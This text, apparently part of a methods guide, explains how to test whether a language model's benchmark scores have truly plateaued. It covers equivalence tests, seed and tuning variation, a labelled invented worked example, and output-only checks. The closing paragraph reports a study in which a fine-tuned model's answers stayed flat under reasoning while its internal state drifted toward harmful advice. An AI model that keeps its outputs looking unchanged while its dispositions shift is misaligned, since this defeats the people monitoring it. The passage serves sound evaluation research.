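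Continuous scores are often less noisy too, though the difference is smaller than it may seem. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, divided the average score of ten models by the standard deviation across them. On ARC Challenge, the ratio was 46 for accuracy and 382 for a score based on the probabilities of the answer options. Both ratios count the 25% expected from guessing as signal. Subtracting it from the averages lowers the ratios to about 17 and 26.

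### Testing for equivalence

Failing to detect an improvement does not show that there was none. With 500 questions, a one-point gain would usually not be statistically significant. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that no test can establish a change of exactly zero, but a researcher can show that the change is smaller than a chosen margin. Drug researchers use this method to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

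For a plateau, the researcher chooses a margin m before seeing the results and measures the change Δ between two checkpoints. The whole 90% confidence interval must then lie inside the margin:

−m < Δ − 1.645 · SE and Δ + 1.645 · SE < m

The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the method combines two tests, one against a gain of m and one against a loss of m, each with a 5% error rate. The results below are invented and use a margin of 1 point.

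| Change | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.30 | −0.4 to +0.6 | A plateau, to within 1 point |
| +0.7 | 0.15 | +0.5 to +0.9 | Still improving, but by less than the margin |
| +2.0 | 0.50 | +1.2 to +2.8 | Still improving by more than the margin |
| +0.5 | 1.20 | −1.5 to +2.5 | Undetermined |

Many reported plateaus probably belong in the last row. With 500 questions and 2% of answers changing, the 90% interval extends 1.04 points either way, so the test cannot confirm a plateau within 1 point even if both checkpoints have the same score. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true plateau, a researcher needs approximately:

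n = 8.56 · d / m²

If d is 2%, that is about 1,700 questions for a 1-point margin and 6,900 for a half-point margin. Singh's tables of required test sizes use 6.18 instead of 8.56, which would be right if only one of the two tests had to succeed. Both must, so the sizes in those tables give about a 60% chance of success instead of the intended 80%.

The choice of margin can decide the result, so researchers should justify it. *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that patients with lower back pain say they feel slightly better once their pain falls by 9 mm on a 100 mm scale, so a smaller difference is hard to call meaningful. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle test in English and Korean, four models' scores differed detectably between the languages, by up to 4.8 points, but still counted as equivalent because the margin was 10 points.

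*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) applies the method to the loss of models that send each token through a few of many subnetworks. Five of ten pairs of designs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were at 0.03. Another design, included to check that the test could detect a real difference, had a loss 0.033 lower than the best of the others, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041. That design would have counted as equivalent at 0.05, the widest margin in the paper. Reporting several margins shows when a finding of equivalence depends on the margin chosen. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) does this for models near the ceiling, using margins of 3, 5 and 7 points.

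The spacing of checkpoints also affects whether a model appears to have plateaued. If a researcher defines a plateau as a change of less than 1 point between neighbouring checkpoints, a model that gains 0.4 points every 10,000 steps could meet that definition and still gain 4 points over 100,000 steps. Two distant checkpoints can also have equal scores because accuracy rose and then fell between them. In *PolyPythias*, accuracy fell between about steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every model size except the largest. A researcher therefore needs to compare distant checkpoints and also check some in between.

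### Variation between training runs

Adding questions reduces the error from question sampling, but not the variation between training runs. Madaan and colleagues measured both with ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting parameters. The figures below are in percentage points, averaged over training.

| Test | Questions | Standard deviation across seeds | 95% sampling interval |
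|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | ±0.93 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | ±2.74 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult BIG-Bench tasks) | 6,511 | 0.87 | ±1.07 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 2.15 | ±8.30 |

Madaan and colleagues note that the seed figures are generally well below the sampling intervals. But the intervals extend about two standard errors either way, so a fair comparison requires doubling the seed figures. On BIG-Bench Hard, the doubled seed figure is 1.7 points, against 1.07 for question sampling, so seeds matter more there.

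Variation between runs can be larger elsewhere. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, a 3-billion-parameter baseline varied by 1.6 points on BLiMP across three seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the sampling error, which was 3.4 points. Models trained from different seeds may also answer different questions correctly even when their accuracy is similar. In *PolyPythias*, agreement between seeds on individual answers settled at about 0.5 on two science tests, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

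A plateau can be false even when it appears across ten seeds. After 210 billion tokens, Madaan and colleagues' models averaged 25.9% on MMLU in the lettered format, about what guessing would give, but 37.5% in the cloze format, so they had learned some of the material. When the researchers trained a similar 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its score in the lettered format jumped at around 800 billion tokens. Repeating a run with new seeds therefore doesn't show whether longer training or a different question format would change the result.

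Researchers without the compute for extra full runs can use partial substitutes. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion parameters each and found that tests whose scores varied more across the last checkpoints also tended to vary more across starting parameters and data orders (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Checkpoint noise can therefore identify unreliable tests, but it doesn't directly measure seed variation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated only the last 10% of a run on three separate sets of data. The average over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, although scores on one test ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. This method misses any variation that arises in the first 90% of training.

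### Poor tuning and false plateaus

Runs with different seeds can also all stall because they share poor hyperparameters, the training settings a developer chooses. If the learning rate stays too high, for example, the updates can keep overshooting, so the loss levels off above the lowest value the model could reach.

Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning small models need before their losses follow a scaling law. They fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on larger ones. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per size, no law was visible, and with 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256.

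Their measurements of how rare good settings are help explain this. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. The chance of finding one such combination is therefore 28% with 4 random attempts, 73% with 16 and over 99% with 64. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% of combinations were that good, so 4 attempts give a 73% chance.

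Lourie and colleagues did not study plateaus in accuracy, but their results imply that a researcher who tried only a few settings may have measured the limit of those settings instead of the model's limit. Tuning matters most for small models, which researchers use most often for controlled experiments.

### An invented example: agreement at 96%

All the numbers in this example are invented. A small model has scored about 96% on subject-verb agreement since step 100,000, and a researcher wants to know whether it has anything left to learn. The test has 2,000 sentence pairs, each with a right and a wrong verb form. The model passes a pair if it gives the right form the higher probability.

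1. **Claim and threshold.** Onset requires a score too high for guessing, and competence requires at least 90%, both on sentences where the nearest noun and the subject differ in number. Saturation requires a change of less than 1 point between steps 100,000 and 200,000, there and on the full test. If about 2% of answers change, the full test needs 1,700 pairs, so 2,000 are enough.

2. **Chance and ceiling.** Guessers average 50% and rarely exceed 52.2%. The model scores 95.9% at the earlier checkpoint and 96.1% at the later one. Linguists find that the key is wrong for 60 pairs, which puts the ceiling at 97.0%. The model chose the correct verb in all 60 and lost the points. On the other 1,940 pairs, the later checkpoint scores 99.1%. Between the checkpoints, 18 answers changed from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong, so the 90% interval for the change is −0.3 to +0.7 points. The plateau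 passes the equivalence test.

3. **Continuous score.** The researcher calculates what share of the two verb forms' combined probability goes to the right one. On the valid pairs, the average is 0.981 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.983 at the later one. The 90% interval for the change is −0.001 to +0.005, inside a preset margin of 0.01.

4. **Seeds and tuning.** Five seeds finish between 95.7% and 96.4%, and their average change between the two checkpoints is 0.1 points. The best of 64 combinations of settings lowers the model's loss from 3.10 to 3.02, but its score is 96.3%, almost the same as before.

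5. **Matched loss.** The tuned model scores 96.0% at the checkpoint where its loss was 3.10. On this test, there is no difference left to explain.

6. **Cue against rule.** Only 40 of the 1,940 valid pairs have a nearest noun that differs in number from the subject. A program that copied the nearest noun's number would score 95.0% on the full test. The researcher writes 1,000 new pairs of this kind and checks the key. The model scores 62% at the earlier checkpoint and 70% at the later one, and the 90% interval for the gain is 5.8 to 10.2 points. On the original test, the same gain would add only about three correct answers in 2,000. The tuned model scores 83% on the new pairs, but only 71% at the checkpoint where its loss was 3.10. Its advantage therefore seems to come from its lower loss.

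7. **Probe baselines.** The researcher trains a probe for the subject's number on sentences in which the nearest noun gives no clue to it. The probe scores 88%, compared with 55% on an untrained model and 60% on a control task with random labels. The model usually has the information it needs.

8. **Causal intervention.** The researcher replaces the internal signal for the subject's number with one from a sentence whose subject has the other number. The model changes its verb in 52% of sentences, against 2% for a random change of the same size. Replacing the signal for the nearest noun's number changes the verb in 34%. The model uses both the rule and the shortcut.

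The model has begun to learn the agreement rule but has not reached competence or saturation. The first five controls revealed no problem because the original test is close to its ceiling. If the researcher had stopped after those five, the conclusion would have been false despite careful statistics. The most informative control was also one of the easiest to run, since it required only 1,000 new sentences.

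### Cost and limited access

Fixing a threshold takes no extra work or computing, and checking an answer key or writing new items takes human work but little computing. Extra seeds and tuning multiply the computing needed for training. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much computing as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million, if the training data grows in proportion to the model. Developers can therefore tune small models thoroughly and train them with many seeds. This helps only if the small models show the ability, and many can't score above chance on difficult tests.

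People who can only send prompts to a finished model can still specify the claim, estimate chance and the ceiling, and write items on which the shortcut fails. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, they can ask each question several times and use the share of correct answers as a continuous score. In an example by Miller, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, taking four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the average score.

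Outside researchers can test what a model relies on by changing the input. In an agreement test, they would change the subject from singular to plural, and separately change only the noun nearest the verb. A model that follows the rule should change its verb only when the subject changes. This shows which words the answer depends on, but not how the model computes it. Without earlier checkpoints, other seeds or internal activations, outside researchers can support claims of competence, and of onset for that model. They can also show that a test no longer separates two versions of the model, but not that the model has nothing left to learn.

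*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes checks that need only a model's outputs. Kaplan compared two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then changed models by known amounts to see whether the test detected the changes. When the test found no change, Kaplan reported how large a change it could have missed. A researcher studying a plateau could do the same by comparing two samples from one checkpoint, and then comparing that checkpoint with an older version known to be weaker.

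Kaplan's results also show that a flat score can mislead when the model reasons before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers hardly changed until that share exceeded three-quarters, although measurements of its internal state shifted steadily. The answers also shifted steadily when reasoning was off. An outside researcher who sees a flat score should run the test with reasoning both on and off.
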